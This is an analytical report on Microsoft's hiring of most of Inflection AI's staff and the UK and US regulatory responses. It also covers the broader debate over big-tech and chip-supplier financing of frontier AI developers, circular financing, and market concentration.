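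### The UK merger decision

The CMA opened a formal investigation in July 2024 and announced its decision on 4 September. It first had to decide whether the deal was a merger, since Microsoft had bought no shares. UK merger law covers the acquisition of an "enterprise", which means the activities of a business or part of them. Buying "bare assets", such as equipment or staff that anyone could find on the open market, does not count.

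Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets, because the employees had resigned and accepted jobs individually, Inflection still owned Pi and its technology, and the new recruits were working on Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot. The CMA replied that economic reality mattered more than form. In its view, Microsoft had gained a team with shared know-how and established projects, and the team had continued its work on consumer AI under a new employer. The CMA said Microsoft could not have gained the same thing by hiring people separately. It added that a team with the relevant know-how may count as an enterprise even without other assets.

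A merger must also be large enough for the CMA to review it. Inflection's UK turnover was too small, so the CMA relied on a second test, which requires both businesses to supply the same kind of product in the UK and together account for at least 25% of its supply. The CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. ChatGPT, Copilot and Pi together received 60–70% of UK web visits to a group of 14 chatbots, and Pi received less than 5% of the visits.

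Pi's small share was enough to bring the deal within the CMA's powers, but it also made harm to competition unlikely. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots in February 2024, well behind the ninth. Inflection regarded Pi's emotional intelligence as its main advantage, but competitors generally saw limited value in the approach, and several were unfamiliar with the company. Microsoft regularly tracked other rivals in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection. Inflection's plans to sell models to businesses were at an early stage, and the potential customers the CMA contacted saw nothing that set Inflection apart. The CMA concluded that there was no realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition in chatbots or foundation models, and cleared the deal.

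Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, had been more concerned in March. He told Reuters that the deal could be seen as an effort to reduce competition in foundation models, because it would leave Inflection a shell of its former self. The CMA has strong evidence that Microsoft did not remove an important rival, but weaker evidence about what Inflection might have become. Its baseline was conditions just before the deal, and nobody suggested a different one. The CMA thought Inflection was unlikely to have grown into a stronger competitor, but much of the evidence for that judgement is redacted.

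### The US inquiry

In the United States, companies had to notify the FTC before making acquisitions worth $119.5 million or more. Microsoft paid more than five times that amount. Fortune (2024) asked on the day of the announcement what the deal was if not an acquisition, and Redmond Channel Partner (2024) later called it an acquisition in all but name. In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a review, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *FTC Opens Antitrust Probe of Microsoft AI Deal*.

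The FTC does not appear to have published an outcome of its Inflection inquiry. *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reports that the agency opened a much broader antitrust investigation of Microsoft near the end of the Biden administration, and that staff were still meeting companies about it in March 2025. It is unclear whether the Inflection inquiry became part of that investigation.

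### Inflection after the deal

Inflection continued under a new chief executive, Sean White, formerly of Mozilla, and Hoffman stayed on its board. It shifted its focus from consumers to businesses, offering Inflection-2.5 to other companies through an API and on Azure. Pi stayed online, but in August 2024, five months after it had been trying to get rid of computing capacity, Inflection announced a cap on messages from free users to reduce the load on its chips.

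The company later released Inflection 3.0 and worked with Intel on a version for businesses, Inflection for Enterprise. Customers could adapt the model, keep the adapted version to themselves and run it on their own machines. Inflection still had a website in 2026, but little is public about its revenue, staff or computing resources since it changed its business.

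## The debate over who finances frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Inflection raised part of the round from its own suppliers, and nine months later one of them hired most of its staff. Economists and competition authorities have since debated whether all frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of the day, will come to depend on a few sellers of chips and cloud computing.

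### The concentration argument

The argument begins with the cost of training. A developer pays for training before it has any users and then pays comparatively little for each reply, as Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, pointed out. Roughly:

cost per user = training cost ÷ number of users + cost of serving one user

The two economists cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. A cost of $100 million comes to $1 per user for a service with 100 million users, but about $17 per user for one with six million, Pi's monthly audience in March 2024. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning one company can supply it more cheaply than several.

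More capable models also need more computing power, so the cost of entering the field keeps rising. Microsoft reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI, nearly as much as Inflection raised in its June 2023 round. Few investors can pay such sums repeatedly. S&P Global (2024) said Microsoft, Amazon and Google were the dominant investors in generative AI because they could offer both cash and computing power.

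A cloud company that provides part of its investment as computing gets some of that investment back as revenue. The contract may also give the company information about the AI developer's technology and a say in the developer's decisions. The large cloud companies also build their own models, so the developer may become a rival.

Vipra and Korinek limited their conclusion to the frontier. They expected strong competition just behind it, because the chips and engineers needed at that level are easier to find. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, support this view. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best closed models. Businesses that can accept that lag have an alternative to the leading developers, which limits what those developers can charge. But someone still has to pay to train the open models, and Meta,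 which released some of the best-known ones, is itself a technology giant.

New companies can also still raise billions. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product, more than Inflection raised in June 2023. The round is good evidence that investors will still back a newcomer. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led it, but Nvidia, a chip supplier, also took part, so it is weaker evidence that a newcomer can do without its suppliers' money.

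### Market studies and merger decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published its first report on foundation models in September 2023. The report proposed principles for the industry and stayed largely neutral about where the market was heading, according to *Will Big Tech dominate AI?*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

At the end of 2023, the data company PitchBook estimated that generative AI start-ups had raised $27 billion that year, and that deals by the cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon made up two-thirds of it (Hammond, 2023, *Generative AI boom largely funded by a handful of tech companies*). That is about $18 billion, of which Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was $10 billion. Without that deal, the three companies' share falls to $8 billion of $17 billion, or about 47%.

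SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants invested more in generative AI startups than VCs this year* (2023) reported that a significant part of the $10 billion was Azure credit, so the cash share was lower still. PitchBook may also have attributed too much of some rounds to the cloud companies. A chart in its *Generative AI VC Trends* (2023) separates "Inflection-Microsoft" from conventional venture capital, although The Information later reported that most of Inflection's money came from investors other than Microsoft. If PitchBook counted whole rounds this way, the two-thirds figure overstates the three companies' own investment.

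By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns," its chief executive said in the announcement of an updated assessment. The authority had counted more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships*. It feared that large companies would restrict access to chips, data and expertise, favour their own models in the phones, search engines and office software they control, or use partnerships to head off competitors.

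The count of 90 does not show how much influence came with each partnership. The CMA's 2024 update, *AI Foundation Models*, also acknowledged that partnerships were an important way for developers to get scarce computing power, and that the large companies had driven some of the innovation.

The FTC obtained evidence about the contracts by ordering Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2024 to provide information on their partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The publicly reported investments came to $24.3 billion, about 19 times Inflection's June 2023 round.

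FTC staff found that the cloud companies had received significant equity and rights to a share of revenue. Some also had board seats, consultation rights or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud, which staff called "circular spending". The cloud companies could also see confidential information, including customers' usage and the developers' revenue, and might use it to build competing products. Staff warned that the contracts could make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers.

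These findings are the best evidence that investment brings the cloud companies revenue, information and influence, because staff saw terms that outsiders could not. But they cover only three partnerships, and staff did not assess whether any company had broken the law. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency, said the partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs (FTC). Two commissioners partly dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

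In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, did not qualify for merger review. Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's small team had qualified. Under UK law, a move from material influence over a company to de facto control, a stronger position, can count as a merger. The CMA found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control. It therefore did not rule on whether the partnership harmed competition.

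### Circular financing

The spending that FTC staff described is a form of circular financing. Suppose a chipmaker sold $400 million of chips last year. This year it sells the same amount to its existing customers and also invests $100 million in a start-up, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. Those chips cost $40 million to make.

The chipmaker's reported sales rise by 25%, to $500 million, although customers using their own money bought no more than before. The $100 million has come back to the chipmaker, which has in effect exchanged $40 million worth of chips for shares. The start-up can buy next year's chips from its own income if it finds paying users; otherwise, the chipmaker loses both a customer and the value of its shares.

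Suppliers have long financed their customers, often for good reasons. *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a study by Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), notes that a supplier can see how intensively a customer uses its products and how quickly the customer is growing. A bank often lacks this information. Such financing works like ordinary supplier credit when the customer can realistically expect to pay from its own sales, but it inflates apparent demand when the orders would disappear without the supplier's money.

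Inflection had no income from Pi, so it relied entirely on investors' money to pay for its orders, but some of those investors had no chips or computing to sell.

Frost and colleagues also measured how common the pattern is. They matched investment deals among 1,246 AI companies from 2021 to 2025 with records of who supplied whom, and called a relationship circular if the investor and the target had also traded with each other at any time in those years. Deals involving other AI companies made up 55.2% of the investment in AI companies. Of the deals between AI companies, 16.1% were circular, but these accounted for 46.4% of the value, so circularity was much more common in large deals. In most circular relationships, the investor was the supplier.

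The 46.4% overstates how much suppliers themselves invested. The researchers counted a round's full value as circular if even one investor traded with the target. Under that rule, Inflection's whole $1.3 billion would count as circular, including the money from Gates and Schmidt.

Anthropic is a harder case than Inflection because it has large revenues. In *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, the economist Baker (2026) accepts that there is nothing wrong with investing in a promising customer, but objects that much of what Anthropic spends on Amazon's and Alphabet's data centres comes directly or indirectly from those two companies, partly because their backing encouraged others to invest. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in 2026, and Alphabet invested $10 billion.

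That $15 billion is less than Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter, which was $17.0 billion according to *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026), a compilation of deals and company filings. Most of Anthropic's present demand therefore does not seem to depend on those investments. Its future purchases are less certain. Anthropic has committed $895 billion, nearly all for computing, and about half is due before the end of 2030. If it pays that half evenly over four years, it will pay about $112 billion a year, compared with current revenue of $68 billion a year.

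Outsiders have trouble judging such cases because companies often disclose little about the terms. The BIS raised this problem in its June 2026 annual report, according to Quartz (2026). The European Central Bank warned in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to gauge. Inflection's round was an early, small example, since the split between cash and cloud credit was not disclosed.

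### The scale in 2025 and 2026

Inflection's $1.3 billion round was remarkable in 2023 but is small by the standards of 2026, when OpenAI announced $122 billion in commitments at a valuation of $852 billion.

| Measure | Inflection, June 2023 | Later figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money in one round | $1.3 billion | $122 billion (OpenAI, 2026) | 94 |
| Valuation | $4 billion (reported) | $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026) | 213 |
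| Chips in one cluster | 22,000 (planned) | 220,000 (2026) | 10 |

The multiple for chips understates the growth in computing power, since newer chips are faster than the H100.

In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure. Microsoft and Nvidia had both invested in Inflection, and their combined maximum investment in Anthropic, one of its former rivals, was more than 11 times Inflection's entire round. At the estimated rent of $385 million a year, $30 billion would have paid for Inflection's planned cluster for about 78 years.

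CoreWeave, which was building that cluster, had come to rely on Microsoft for 62% of its revenue in 2024. That was about $1.2 billion, or three times the estimated annual rent for Inflection's chips. Inflection had avoided renting from Microsoft by choosing CoreWeave over Azure, but a start-up that did the same a year later would have been using a provider that depended on Microsoft's orders.

Nvidia's stakes in its customers were worth $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier, according to Francis. These are values on Nvidia's books, so the increase may reflect rising share prices as well as new investment. Announced deals can also shrink. *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report that Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Press reports in July 2026 put a later financing plan between the two companies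 at $600 billion, but the contract they signed in August was a guarantee of $105 billion.

Suppliers now also back several competing developers. Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. A developer with several suppliers can bargain with them. S&P Global observed in early 2024 that rivalry between backers helped start-ups raise money. This weakens the claim that each developer will fall under one cloud company's control, but it does less to ease concerns about concentration, because the same few companies hold stakes across the industry.

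The growing use of debt has added a risk that Inflection's round hardly posed. Its investors bought shares, so they would have borne most of the loss if the company had failed. In November 2026, the US Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion in future leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven large technology companies, none of it recorded as debt on their balance sheets. That figure is a maximum that adds up payments over many years, so it is not comparable with ordinary debt. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that data-centre developers borrow against such leases, and that life insurers and bond funds hold some of the riskier debt. If demand for AI disappoints, the losses could therefore reach far beyond the companies' shareholders.

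### Later hire-and-license deals

Other large companies soon made deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. In June 2024 Amazon hired the founders of Adept, a developer of AI agents, and licensed its technology. Two months later Google rehired the founders of Character.AI and licensed its models, reportedly for $2.7 billion. Character.AI's investors reportedly sold at a valuation of $2.5 billion, two and a half times its March 2023 valuation. Inflection had promised its June 2023 investors 1.1 times their money. Google made a reported $2.4 billion deal with the coding start-up Windsurf in July 2025, and Nvidia made a deal worth about $20 billion with the chip designer Groq that December.

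In April 2024, before it investigated the Inflection deal, the CMA mentioned Microsoft's hiring of Suleyman in an update as an example of the competition for talent. By September it had decided that hiring a team could count as a merger. In the United States, the FTC reportedly asked Amazon about Adept, and the Justice Department reportedly examined Google's deal with Character.AI. Ferguson, by then the FTC's chair, said in January 2026 that the agency would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review.

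### Concentration and safety

Some people who worry about advanced AI would prefer fewer developers. Companies under pressure from competitors may cut safety research or release models too early, and a government can monitor three developers more easily than thirty. Vipra and Korinek thought that a monopoly by a responsible developer would be better than breakneck competition, because society would have more time to understand and regulate the technology.

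This depends on the developer staying responsible. The two economists doubted that companies' stated safety goals would withstand the profit motive, and suggested that Microsoft's and Google's investments might lead OpenAI and Anthropic to give safety less priority. They also gave the opposite argument, that a few companies earning monopoly profits could afford to build more dangerous models sooner and would have more influence over the governments regulating them.

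A small number of companies can also race each other. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the AI boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the market, and finds that companies invest more than the benefits to society justify. The paper does not cover safety, but the same incentive could lead a developer to rush its testing. How hard companies race may therefore depend less on how many there are than on how much they expect to lose by coming second. When Inflection stopped developing frontier models, there was one fewer developer to oversee, but most of its staff continued building consumer AI at a company with far more computing power.

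Vipra and Korinek wanted governments to keep the market open to newcomers and to regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities. They suggested that, as a last resort, governments could bar investors in frontier developers from also investing in computing. Such a rule would have kept Microsoft and Nvidia out of Inflection's round.

### Two readings of Inflection

Rivlin reports that the founders needed another $2 billion, which supports the view that independent developers cannot last. On this view, a better chatbot would only have delayed the problem, because more users would have raised computing costs and each new model would have cost more to train.

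The CMA's evidence of Pi's weak position suggests another explanation, that capital alone is not enough to make a company competitive. Inflection had enough money to train models close to GPT-4's level with less than a quarter of its planned chips, so a shortage of computing power does not explain why Pi attracted so few users.

By May 2023 Anthropic had raised about as much as Inflection would raise that June, at almost the same valuation. Three years later it was valued at $965 billion. Such different results from similar starting capital favour the second reading. But Anthropic also took $8 billion from Amazon in 2023 and 2024, and more from Google, while Inflection raised no further round before most of its staff left. Anthropic's success is good evidence that a start-up can become a leading developer with its suppliers' money, but it does not show whether one could do so without that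 money.
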